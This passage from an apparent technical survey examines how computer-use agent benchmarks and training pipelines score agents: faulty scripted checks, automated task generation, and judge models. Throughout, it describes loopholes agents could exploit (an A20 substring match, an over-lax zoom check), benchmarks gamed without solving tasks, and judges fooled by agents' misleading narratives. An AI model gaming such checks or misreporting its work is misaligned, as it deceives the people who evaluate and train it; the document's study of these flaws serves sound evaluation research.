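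At that rate, 10,000 training tasks would take about 49,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work for one person. Reusing functions would reduce the time, but Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Windows Agent Arena*, show that reuse has limits. They adapted about two thirds of their 154 tasks from OSWorld, which runs mainly on Linux. They had to change file paths and commands for Windows, and they also corrected some starting states and evaluator functions.

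### Repairs after release

Before its first release, OSWorld went through four rounds of checks that took over 400 hours. Fifteen months after the release, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced fixes for more than 300 reported problems. About ten people had spent roughly two months on them. If they worked full-time, the repair took about 3,200 hours, considerably more than building the benchmark. The lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined."

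The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the repaired benchmark and still found serious errors in about 10% of its tasks. These included wrong reference answers, overly vague instructions and faulty checks.

Many of the known faults make a check too strict. One OSWorld task was to find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the check also required a time of 12 PM, which was not in the instruction. In AndroidWorld, *ScopeAct* (2026) found five templates whose checks reject valid results. In two of these, the task is to set the screen to maximum brightness. The phone displays 100% for any stored value from 249 to 255, but the checks accept only 255. Accepting the valid results changed between 0 and 12 of the 348 outcomes for each agent tested, or at most 3.4%.

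Emails and dates cause similar problems. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes corrections to a benchmark of office tasks that agents complete through software tools. Ten tasks gave the agent the text of an email with each line break written as the two characters "\n", while the answer key contained real line breaks. An agent that copied the text exactly failed all ten. Another error shifted a date cutoff by one day, which made the answer key wrong for a handful of email and calendar tasks.

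Reviews of whole benchmarks have also found faults of this kind. *ScienceCUA* (2026) revised 37 of the 169 tasks in a benchmark of scientific software and removed one more. Fifteen of the revised tasks had unclear instructions, 12 had errors in the task or its expected answer, and 10 had checks that excluded valid methods or results. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks in WebArena and replaced a crude method of matching text, which reduced wrongly rejected successes by about 11% for the one agent it tested. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviewed a 165-task subset of the original WebArena and reports that text matching, answer formats and incomplete state checks can all change a score even when what the agent achieved is the same.

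In training, a check that is too strict can both withhold reward and reinforce unwanted behaviour. One of the faulty AndroidWorld checks requires a file name without an extension, although the note-taking app adds ".md" by default. If every attempt keeps the default, the whole group fails and contributes no reward signal. If one attempt happens to remove the extension, GRPO reinforces that behaviour, and the agent learns to remove extensions when no user asked it to.

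Other checks are too lax. One OSWorld task opens a spreadsheet at 260% zoom, and the agent must zoom out "a little bit". The check accepts any lower zoom level, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task to find the shortest walking route, where a driving route can pass if the check covers only the points along the way. The original WebArena could also accept an agent that ran out of steps while it happened to be on the right page. According to ServiceNow's notes on *WebArena Verified*, the new version prevents this by requiring the agent to report whether it succeeded.

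Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers got high scores on eight agent benchmarks, including OSWorld, without solving any of the tasks.

### Live websites and closed apps

A scripted check works best on software that the developer can reset, read and keep unchanged. A live website usually allows none of this. The developer cannot unsend a real email, query a bank's database or stop an airline from redesigning its search page.

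OSWorld includes some live websites, which accounted for much of XLANG Lab's repair work. Some sites blocked the agents as robots or required them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. An internet speed test site removed the export button that one task depended on. When the right answer changes over time, OSWorld's scripts can fetch the current value from the web during grading, but these scripts also break when the site changes.

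Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks still rely on live data. The check for one hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page structure, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass. Most evaluations also leave out eight tasks that use Google Drive, because Google accounts cause technical difficulties.

Closed apps are hard to check because their data often sits on a company's servers or in a form that outsiders cannot read. Rawles and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing apps that need no login and store their data on the phone. They used the phone's built-in apps and fixed versions of open-source ones. This makes the checks dependable but excludes many of the apps that people use most, such as those for banking and social media.

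*OSWorld 2.0* instead runs its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. The developers control the data in these copies and can inspect it after each attempt. Building the copies takes work, though, and an agent trained on a copy may learn details that don't carry over to the real service.

### An audit of 150 failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet independently reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from each attempt. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' answers.

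| Benchmark | Failures audited | Check was wrong | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In 10.7% of cases, the agent had done the task but the check rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible or part of its environment had stopped working. In total, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%.

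The errors differed by type of check. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, while OSWorld's scripts missed valid alternative solutions. AssistantBench uses the open web, and its broken tasks involved CAPTCHAs and search engines that had stopped working. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no wrong verdicts. That is encouraging for checks of stored data, but there were only 24 attempts, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

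The labels are uncertain too. On the 104 attempts that people reviewed, the share of verdicts labelled wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on which model or group labelled them. This sample included every case on which the models had disagreed, so disagreement on ordinary cases is probably lower.

The 10.7% is a share of rejected attempts, which makes it different from the share of successes that the checks miss. If a check has no false positives, the share of its rejections that are wrong is

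$$f = \frac{p(1-\rho)}{p(1-\rho) + (1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the agent's true success rate and ρ is the check's recall. With $f$ = 0.107, recall would be about 97% for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, 88% for one that succeeds half the time and only 52% for one that succeeds 20% of the time. The same audit result could therefore come from an excellent check or a poor one. To work out recall, one would also need to know how many attempts each benchmark accepted.

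The audit also cannot reveal false positives, because it includes only attempts that the benchmarks rejected. If a benchmark accepts 400 of 1,000 attempts, an audit that samples only the 600 rejected ones would give the same result whether none or 100 of the accepted attempts were failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and leave an audit of accepted attempts to future work. This is a serious gap for training, since false positives tend to do more damage than missed successes.

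Repairs to benchmarks may also miss failures that a check wrongly accepts. Much of the feedback behind OSWorld-Verified came from companies that build agents, which have more reason to report successes that a check rejected than failures that it accepted. By design, the corrections in *ScopeAct* can only change a verdict from failure to success.

### How far to trust a script

Some researchers treat scripted checks as almost error-free. Dai and colleagues consider them highly accurate and object mainly to the labour they require. *TimeWarp* recommends its own scripts as a fast and reliable reward for GRPO, and reports that they agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of a teacher agent's trajectories. Others are much more critical. Dong, Ma and colleagues call the scripts behind many benchmark scores brittle and warn that a check less strict than the task it scores invites reward hacking. *OSWorld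 2.0* also warns that strong agents can exploit vague scoring criteria.

The disagreement comes partly from the tasks. *TimeWarp*'s scripts mostly compare short answers, numbers and lists with a reference, which leaves less room for unexpected solutions than editing a document does. Its agreement figure is also weak evidence of how well the scripts would work in training, because a script and a judge can make the same mistake, and a teacher agent that is not learning from the script is not pushed to find its weaknesses.

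The two sides also mean different things by reliability. A script is perfectly consistent, so nearly all its errors are systematic. If it accepts a shortcut once, it will accept it in every later attempt, whereas a judge model might reject it some of the time.

However, a fault in a script usually affects only one task, or the few tasks that share a function, while a judge that accepts confident closing messages as proof of success can make the same mistake on any task. A developer can also read a script, find the faulty line and fix it permanently. Scripts are therefore the better choice when the result has a clear record and few acceptable forms, provided that someone tests the scripts first. In the dentist task, this describes the calendar half but not the email half.

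*OSWorld 2.0* gives an example of thorough testing. A coding agent writes tests for each check, and two people complete the task independently. Several strong AI agents then attempt it so that the developers can look for unexpected solutions. The developers search both for ways to earn credit without doing the task and for good solutions that score too low. For the dentist task, the tests should include deliberate failures, such as an emptied calendar, an unsent draft and a message to Samira.

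## Generating tasks and scripted checks automatically

OSWorld took nearly five hours of human work per task, far too much for a training run that needs thousands of tasks. Several groups have tried to keep the precision of scripts while having language models do the work. A model writes the instruction, the starting state and the check as one package, and other models test the package before an agent trains on it. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each accepted task cost about one dollar and took under four minutes. At that price, the number of checks is hardly a constraint, and the main concern is how many of them are correct.

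### How one pipeline builds a task

*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its pipeline in unusual detail. Its software includes imitations of Gmail and Google Calendar, so the dentist task can illustrate the pipeline.

The pipeline first has a model compile a tree of each application's features from documentation and web research. The tree for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc has 147 end points, such as conditional formatting. A model then picks features from the tree and writes an instruction and a list of what the starting state must contain. For the dentist task, the list would include an appointment on Friday and a contact called Sam. The pipeline rejects instructions that closely resemble earlier ones.

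An agent called the Generator then writes two scripts, and each runs on its own virtual machine. One script creates the starting state. The other, the reference solution, creates the state that a successful attempt should produce, with the appointment on Monday and a message to Sam in the sent mail. In Wang and colleagues' published examples, the reference solution edits the data directly instead of clicking through the interface, so it doesn't show that an agent could reach the same state with a mouse and keyboard.

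Another agent, the Discriminator, writes the check. It can read the instruction, the list of contents and the state of both machines, but not the Generator's scripts. Wang and colleagues separate the two agents because a single agent writing both parts tends to write a check that retraces how it built the finished state. On the imitation websites, the check can request a list of the differences between the starting state and the current one. For the dentist task, this list should show a new start time for one event and one new sent message, and anything else could be a side effect.

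The pipeline accepts the package only if all of the following hold:

- Both of the Generator's scripts run without errors.
- The check returns 1 on the finished state.
- The check returns 0 on the starting state.
- A scan of the check's code finds no forbidden shortcuts, such as setting a success flag without computing anything or awarding points merely because a file exists.

If any condition fails, the Discriminator writes a report and the agents try again, for up to five rounds. Most packages that still fail have ambiguous instructions or describe something impossible, so more rounds would not help.

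Two more filters follow. First, models from several families vote on whether the instruction, starting state and check fit together, which removed about 3,100 packages. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times through the interface. The check and a judge model that looks at the final screenshot each score every attempt. If the two scores differ too much, the Discriminator revises the check. This step removed another 1,278 tasks, which Claude either never solved or solved too easily. Of the roughly 36,500 packages that entered these two filters, 32,112 (88%) remained. That percentage excludes packages that failed in the earlier rounds.

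Lv and colleagues' pipeline, VeriGen, tries out the interface earlier. One agent proposes a task and its check, and another reviews them without running anything. Meanwhile, a third does a dry run in a live container, an isolated copy of the operating system, to see whether the goal is reachable and the check gives the right verdict. With the full pipeline, 94.5% of the generated checks could run, compared with 62.3% without the reviewing agent, though a check that runs can still give the wrong verdict.

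### Keeping benchmark tasks out of the training set

The models that write these tasks may well have seen OSWorld's tasks in their training data, and could reproduce them. An agent trained on such copies would get a misleadingly high score on OSWorld. To guard against this, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, remove instructions that mean the same as a benchmark instruction and, in some domains, tasks that start from an identical configuration. They also verify that the success conditions and reference files don't overlap with the benchmark's.

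Lv and colleagues audited 1,049 of their desktop training tasks for overlap with OSWorld. No instruction matched a benchmark instruction exactly, two were near-duplicates, and 22 tasks reused a benchmark check.

These tests check for copies, but a task can resemble a benchmark without copying it. VeriGen's desktop tasks cover the same ten categories of software as OSWorld, and some started from a benchmark task or its environment. A gain on OSWorld therefore shows that the agent improved on the kind of task the generator imitated, but it is weaker evidence that the agent improved on other software.

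### Checks for real desktop software

Projects that write checks for existing desktop programs differ mainly in how they look for faulty checks. In EvoCUA, one vision-language model writes each task's instruction and check together. The system runs the check's code in a sandbox and returns any errors to the model until the code works. A reference agent then attempts the tasks, and Xue and colleagues compare how often the check and a separate reward model accept its attempts. If the two acceptance rates differ widely, people inspect a sample. The process yielded tens of thousands of tasks.

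VeriGen produced over 24,000 tasks, but only about 12%, nearly 3,000, passed every filter. Some of the rest were sound but unsuitably easy or hard, and the pipeline removes these because a task that the agent always passes or always fails gives GRPO no training signal. If the cost of one dollar per task applies to the larger pool, each task that passed cost about eight dollars, which is still very cheap.

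VeriGen also makes new tasks from the agent's own attempts. When the agent fails, a model finds the step where it first went wrong and splits the task into easier ones. When the agent succeeds on several similar tasks, the model chains them into a longer one. An agent that can reschedule an appointment and can write an email might get the dentist task next.

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) build tools for checking each program before they generate tasks. For each of 33 desktop programs, an agent writes about 18 commands on average that read the program's state, and tests them on the running program. A model then proposes tasks without seeing the list of commands, so it can't favour tasks because the commands make them easy to check. If a task depends on something that no command reads, the agent writes a new command. Tasks can share commands, which reduces the work needed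 for each one. For example, a command that lists a mail program's sent messages can be used for every task that involves sending an email. The resulting benchmark has 1,000 tasks with about seven checks each. Wei and colleagues used it to evaluate agents, not to train them.

### Building software that a script can read

Other groups generate the software as well, so that a script can read all of its state. Cao and colleagues' GUI-Genesis rebuilds phone applications as small web programs and has 969 tasks. Wang and colleagues describe two similar projects. InfiniteWeb, which has 600 tasks, starts from tests of the tasks a website must support and generates the website from them. AutoWebWorld models a website as a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states and the actions that lead from one to another, so a program can work out in advance which actions reach the goal.

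CUA-Gym combines the two strategies, with 16 desktop environments and 94 imitation websites. To build a website, one agent researches the real product and writes a design, another writes the code, and a third tries every button and link in a browser and reports what doesn't work. The typical site has about 5,700 lines of code. The same imitation of Gmail can start with an empty inbox or a crowded one, and many agents can use it at once without seeing each other's changes.

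A generated site can have a readable state and still be broken. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites for domains such as shopping, banking and healthcare. The average site had 12.4 defects, including broken links and details that differed from page to page. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible to complete.

Fixed rules that tested links and data raised the share of feasible tasks only to 53.2%, because they missed problems such as a workflow with a missing step. A single GPT-4 reviewer raised it to 70.4%. Zhang and colleagues' system, which repeatedly looks for defects and repairs them, reached 94.8% in about 18 minutes per site. A very small model trained on the repaired sites succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on synthetic sites it had not seen before, but on only 38.5% when the researchers removed the component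 that tests whether tasks are feasible.

### What agents learned from generated tasks

| Tasks from | Model trained | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | OSWorld | 30.6% | 46.1% |
| Xue and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | OSWorld | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | OSWorld | 33.9% | 67.7% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld | 41.8% | 68.7% |
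| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |

Generated tasks and checks account for only part of these large gains. Of the 15.7 points EvoCUA gained with the 32-billion-parameter model, nearly five came from a fuller set of actions, such as holding down a key while clicking. About eight came from imitating successful attempts and learning to prefer better actions over worse ones. Both methods used the generated checks to identify successful attempts. Little of the improvement came from the kind of online reinforcement learning that GRPO performs.

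ScaleCUA used GRPO. Its Qwen3.5-9B agent reached 63.7% without concentrating practice on tasks it passed about half the time, and 62.2% without a more efficient way of training on long series of screenshots. Adding tasks made from the agent's own attempts raised the score from 64.6% to 68.7%. Lv and colleagues' only baseline without generated tasks is the original model, so their results don't show whether the same number of hand-written tasks would have taught the agent more.

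Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained their models to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller model then scored about 53% on OSWorld, slightly below where it started, so the improvement to 62.1% came from reinforcement learning with the generated checks. A run with 12,000 tasks did better than runs with 3,000 or 1,400, and its score was still rising. However, the largest runs used only one random seed each.

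CUA-Gym's checks give partial credit. Its training method subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a step that can erase the difference between half a success and a full one. If only one attempt in a group of four earns any reward, its advantage is 0.375 for half a success and 0.75 for a full one.

### How often generated checks are wrong

Lv and colleagues had experts review 160 attempts, ten for each category of software. The checks agreed with the experts on 82.5% of them. On the 100 desktop attempts, the checks accepted 69 of the 82 that the experts counted as successes, a recall of 84%. Worryingly, they also accepted nine of the 18 failures, a false-positive rate of 50%. Both failed attempts in the mail program Thunderbird passed. The checks for scientific software did much better, accepting 31 of 35 successes and two of 25 failures.

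Eighteen failures is a small sample, so the true false-positive rate for the desktop tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 74%. But it can't be that high for every agent. The much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B passed 12.6% of the 150 generated tasks it attempted. If the checks accept successes at least as often as failures, the false-positive rate α can't exceed the overall pass rate, so it was at most about 13% for this model.

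One explanation is that the experts reviewed attempts by a more capable agent, whose failures came closer to success. A check may reject an attempt that never opened the calendar but accept one that moved the wrong appointment. If so, the false-positive rate would rise as the agent improves. ScaleCUA's agent still improved by 27 points on OSWorld, where people wrote the checks. This fits the theory of noisy rewards, since recall was well above the false-positive rate.

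Models can find and repair many of these errors. Wei and colleagues had a strong agent carry out 450 simple tasks and compared each check's result with a language model's judgment of the same attempt. They traced 76 disagreements to faulty checks, although the underlying commands had passed their tests. An agent repaired 68 of the 76 within three rounds. On a separate set of 120 attempts, the checks' agreement with human verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. A judge model agreed with the human verdicts on 95 of the 120, or 79%.

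The repair process detects an error only if the check and the reviewing model give different results. If both accept the same failed attempt, the error remains.

### Misunderstandings shared by the task and the check

Suppose the Generator takes "email the change to Sam" to mean sending Sam a calendar invitation. Its finished state then contains an invitation and no ordinary email. The Discriminator can't read the Generator's scripts, but it reads the same instruction and notes on the software and can inspect the finished state, so it may well write a check that looks for an invitation. The check returns 1 on the finished state and 0 on the starting state, so the package meets every condition, even though an agent that sends Sam an ordinary email earns no reward.

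The later filters could still catch this. If Claude sends a normal email each time, the judge model should accept the attempts that the check rejects, and the disagreement would send the check back for revision. But this works only if Claude or the judge interprets the instruction differently from the two agents that built the task, and different models often make the same mistakes, as the earlier evidence on panels of judges showed.

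One of Wang and colleagues' published examples may contain a fault of this kind. The agent must read poll results in an imitation of the chat program Slack, then make a slide deck that ends with a "Q2 roadmap commitment". The check requires the last slide to list exactly three committed items, as the reference solution does, but the instruction doesn't mention a number. Unless a chat message gives the number, an agent that commits to two or four features would lose points for a choice the instruction left open.

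This kind of mistaken check is hard to detect from training results, because the reward rises as the agent learns to send invitations or list three items. Human review is more likely to expose the problem, but reviewing every task would bring back much of the labour that automatic generation was meant to save.

### What a reference solution can't show

The reference solution tests a check at only two points, the starting state and one finished state. For the dentist task, a check that accepts any change to the calendar would pass both tests, but it would also reward an agent that deleted the appointment.

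A spreadsheet task from CUA-Gym shows how real checks can go wrong between these points. The agent must use the TEXT function to pad employee numbers to five digits. In the second row, the reference solution is `=TEXT(A2,"00000")`. The check requires each formula to begin with `=TEXT(`, so a valid formula that first tests whether the cell is empty would earn only 0.3 out of 1. The check also searches this row's formula for "A2", which appears in "A20" too. An agent that pointed all five formulas at empty cells such as A20 and A30 could get full marks. People make this mistake too, as in the earlier example of "10" and "100", but a pipeline can repeat it across thousands of tasks before anyone reads the code.

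Testing a check on more end states helps. Wei and colleagues' tests include cases that a command should reject as well as cases it should accept. Claude's attempts in CUA-Gym provide other routes to success and some natural failures. But Claude isn't being trained against the check, so its attempts are unlikely to expose every loophole.

Requiring a strong model to solve each task can also remove good tasks. If Claude never succeeds according to either the check or the judge, the pipeline discards the task as probably impossible. Some of these tasks may be sound but too hard for Claude, and they could be the most useful ones for training an agent already close to Claude's level.

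Checks of the final state also don't cover how the agent got there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. For example, an agent could delete Sam's contact, create it again and still pass.

### From synthetic to real software

The imitation websites in CUA-Gym leave out logins, network delays, limits on how often a user can act, and most server failures. When an agent sends an email in the imitation of Gmail, the program adds it to the stored data. The message can't get stuck in the outbox, so an agent trained there has no reason to learn to check for stuck messages.

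Wang and colleagues take the gains on WebArena as evidence that skills learned on their imitation websites transfer to other browser environments. WebArena's sites are different from the 94 used in training, so it is a fair test of whether the agent merely memorised the training sites. But the gains of 3.7 and 2.0 points are much smaller than those on OSWorld, and some of the improvement may have come from the desktop tasks also used in training. WebArena also uses copies of websites, so success there doesn't show that an agent can cope with live ones.

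Zhang and colleagues report better transfer to WebArena and two other web benchmarks after training on their repaired sites. Their agent has fewer than ten million parameters and reads the structure of a page instead of a screenshot, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that work from screenshots.

Training on a wider range of software might help. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a model imitate Claude's successful attempts. Drawing 3,000 attempts from 80 environments instead of 10 brought a modest improvement, and doubling the number of attempts to 6,000 brought a larger one. They conclude that more data can't replace variety, but to support that they would have needed to test 6,000 attempts from only 10 environments, which they didn't do.

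Agents trained on real desktop software have trouble with unfamiliar programs too. EvoCUA-8B scores 46.1% on OSWorld but only 10.9% on OpenComputer, while GPT-5.4 goes from 75.0% to 68.3%. The general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B falls just as sharply as EvoCUA-8B, from 41.8% to 7.8%, so EvoCUA-8B's drop may have more to do with model size than with its generated training tasks.

### Tasks that resist scripting

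Some results are hard to check even when a script can read every file. Wei and colleagues give the example of a diagram in which an arrow should connect two boxes. The file lists the arrow and the boxes, but a script may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly joins the right ones. The researchers found 17 generated tasks with at least one such requirement. That is few compared with the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, but the pipeline had already filtered out proposals whose results it couldn't inspect, so the number is weak evidence of how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

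A pipeline can also turn an open-ended task into a checkable one by testing only the parts that a script can measure. The check for the slide deck counts the slides, looks for certain words and figures, and confirms that a five-page PDF exists. A deck with overlapping text or a confusing layout could pass. Training on many such tasks would reward an agent for including the required items but not for making the slides readable.

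Wei and colleagues mark visual requirements for a judge model to assess, and they leave tasks that have them out of the benchmark to keep its scores reproducible. A training set that excluded these tasks would contain few in which layout or visual design matters.

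## Using a judge model on recorded screens

A person can see that the text on a slide overlaps, even when a script finds nothing wrong with the file. Judge models can grade such results because they work from the same screenshots a person would look at. The simplest kind is the single-pass judge, which reads the recording of a finished attempt and returns one verdict. It can't open the software or collect further evidence. Its prompt contains the instruction and part of the trajectory, and usually asks for written reasoning before the verdict.

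### What the judge receives

The designer of a judge chooses which screenshots to show it and whether to include the agent's actions, reasoning and final answer. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge, one phone screen at a time, whether the screen showed a completed task. The prompt included a few example attempts with human verdicts. This suited tasks such as searching an online shop for a headset and selecting the first result, where the last screen usually shows whether the agent succeeded.

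Bai and colleagues report an average error of 2.8% against human judgment. That figure appears to compare overall success rates, in which opposite mistakes cancel out. In *StructAgent* (2026), for example, the judge disagreed with human labels on 21 of 150 attempts (14%). But because it missed 14 successes and accepted seven failures, its estimate of the overall success rate was off by only 4.7 percentage points.

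No single screen shows both halves of the dentist task, so a judge of this kind would have to reject every attempt or accept some on partial evidence. Checking every screen also gives the judge many chances to accept a failed attempt by mistake. If it has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each screen, independent of the others, it will accept about 45% of failed attempts that have 30 screens.

WebVoyager's judge, also from 2024, receives the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or only the latest ones if there are too many. It does not receive the list of actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, about as often as people agreed with each other.

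In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) also gave their judge every screenshot but withheld the agent's written responses. They prompted the model to describe what success would look like, go through the screenshots one by one, and then judge the final state, so an attempt that completes the task and later undoes it should fail. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, evaluated each attempt four times, and the agent earned a reward only if all four answers were "success".

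*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, which is designed to keep only the useful screenshots. It calls a model several times but still produces a single verdict from the recording.

### WebJudge on the dentist task

Suppose an attempt at the dentist task has 24 screenshots. WebJudge first has a model list the key points in the instruction, which might be that the appointment is on Monday at 10:00, that it is no longer on Friday, and that Sam has an email with the new time.

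A model then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. According to *FocusMem* (2026), the official settings send screenshots that score at least 3 to the next step, up to a limit of 50. The edited calendar entry and the finished email would probably score 5, and a menu that the agent opened by mistake would score 1.

Finally, the judge receives the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, but not the agent's final answer. If the screenshots and actions show an email to Sam with the right time, followed by a click on "Send", the judge will probably accept the attempt.

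But the next screenshot might show the inbox with a small notice that the mail program is offline. An inbox seems to have little to do with a dentist appointment, so the model might give this screenshot a 2. The judge would then not see the only visible sign that the email was not sent.

The whole procedure takes 26 requests, one for each screenshot and two more for the key points and the verdict. Xue, Qi and colleagues also trained a small model to select the screenshots, so only two requests go to a large model.

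In its developers' tests, WebJudge agreed with people about 85% of the time. With o4-mini it reached 85.7%, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge under the same conditions. Rosset and colleagues report much less favourable results on their own labelled attempts, with false-positive rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge, against nearly zero for a multi-stage verifier they built themselves. Both accounts may be right, because a judge that reliably recognises successes can have high overall agreement even if it is poor at detecting failures.

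### Why judges make mistakes

*CUARewardBench* (2025) tested seven models on 272 attempts at OSWorld tasks that people had labelled. Its developers then sorted 53 mistakes by the best of these models, GLM-4.5V:

| Cause | Mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 19 | The judge recognised a correct decimal setting, then argued itself out of it |
| Misread screenshot | 16 | It overlooked a few characters that the agent had failed to strike through |
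| Misunderstood action | 9 | It thought the agent had not clicked "OK" |
| Lack of software knowledge | 8 | It confused enlarging text with magnifying the whole screen |
| Evidence not on screen | 1 | It could not tell whether an image file was under 600 KB |

In the last case, the agent had compressed the image, but no screenshot showed the file size. A stronger judge would not help with this, though it might well avoid many of the other mistakes. Missing evidence is probably more common than one case in 53, because all the attempts had fewer than 25 steps and the labellers, who worked from existing recordings, may also have missed some hidden failures.

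Evidence can also be missing because the designer left it out. Yang and colleagues compared several versions of their judge on a set of attempts that they had labelled by hand:

| What the judge received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot only | 47.5% | 40.4% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% |
| All screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% |

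The last screenshot alone gave the lowest recall, since some tasks can only be judged by comparing the screen before and after an action. However, sending every screenshot can exceed a model's input limits. *OSWorld-Pro* reports that judging a whole trajectory in one request, which could mean hundreds of screenshots and 500 MB of data, worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, number of images or input length.

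Even a judge that receives every screenshot can overlook one fatal failure among many successful steps. Li and colleagues call this evidence dilution. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop recordings, includes a 115-step example. The instruction specified a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon. They then did the recolouring and export as requested, so nearly everything in the recording looked right.

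Similar mistakes occur in short attempts. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the shopping cart but never bought it, and the judge accepted the attempt.

Judges also rely too much on the agent's account. In another of their examples, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Sun and colleagues found that judges give more weight to the agent's narrative than to the screen. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that misleading agent reasoning can sharply raise judges' false-positive rates even when the actions and screenshots stay the same.

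The comparison by Yang and colleagues shows that this effect can occur without deliberate deception. Adding the agent's responses raised the judge's recall by almost 13 points, but the precision and recall figures imply that the judge also accepted about 76% more failures as successes.

A judge that receives only screenshots, without the agent's words, can't tell whether the agent answered a user's question, such as how long it takes to drive to a park. For such tasks, the judge should probably also receive the agent's final answer, but treat it as a claim to check against the screenshots.

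### AgentRewardBench

The best-known test of these judges contains 1,302 attempts at web tasks. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran agents based on four models on tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts recorded whether each attempt succeeded, caused side effects or repeated steps without making progress.

None of the 12 judges reached a precision of 70%. The best, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. It received the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements. The benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. One script rejected an answer that correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, because it accepted only the exact name.

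These errors distorted the agents' scores in opposite directions. On WebArena, the experts counted 42.3% of one agent's attempts as successes, while the GPT-4o judge accepted 50.0% and the scripts accepted 25.6%.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues conclude that judges with a precision below 70% are not yet reliable enough, and that figure does seem low for training. But precision depends on how often the agents succeed. Li and colleagues count 295 successes and 811 failures in the 1,106 test attempts. These counts imply a false-positive rate of about 13% for GPT-4o and about 4% for the scripts, so ρ − α is 0.70 for the judge and 0.52 for the scripts.

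If the errors were random, the judge and the scripts would do about equally well when the agent succeeds 10% of the time. By the earlier GRPO formula, the gap between the average advantages of a success and a failure would be 1.75 with the judge and 1.81 with the scripts. At a 50% success rate, the judge would do better, with a gap of 1.40 against 1.14. But the judge's errors are not random, and an agent can learn to write the confident accounts that cause some of them.

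Giving the judge more information did not always help. GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot alone and 62.1% when it also received the accessibility tree. Judges were very poor at detecting side effects, and only 6% to 8% of the attempts that GPT-4o mini flagged had actually caused one. On the dentist task, such a judge would be a poor safeguard against an agent that deletes another appointment along the way.

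Newer models have passed the 70% mark, but not by much. Li and colleagues report precisions between 66% and 73% for plain judges based on Qwen3-VL models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tested late-2026 models on 292 of the attempts, leaving out those the experts had marked as unsure. Some of the models were "decision models", which are meant to replace larger judges. One of them, pplx-decider 1.2, reached a precision of 77.4% and a recall of 70.7%.

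This is not clearly better than GPT-4o's result, because the higher precision came with lower recall. On this smaller set, ρ − α is about 0.61. A designer could trade precision against recall by changing the score at which the model accepts an attempt. The model scored a random success above a random failure 92.1% of the time, which is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on where that score is set. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus did about equally well. Side effects remained difficult for the decision models.

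### OGRBench

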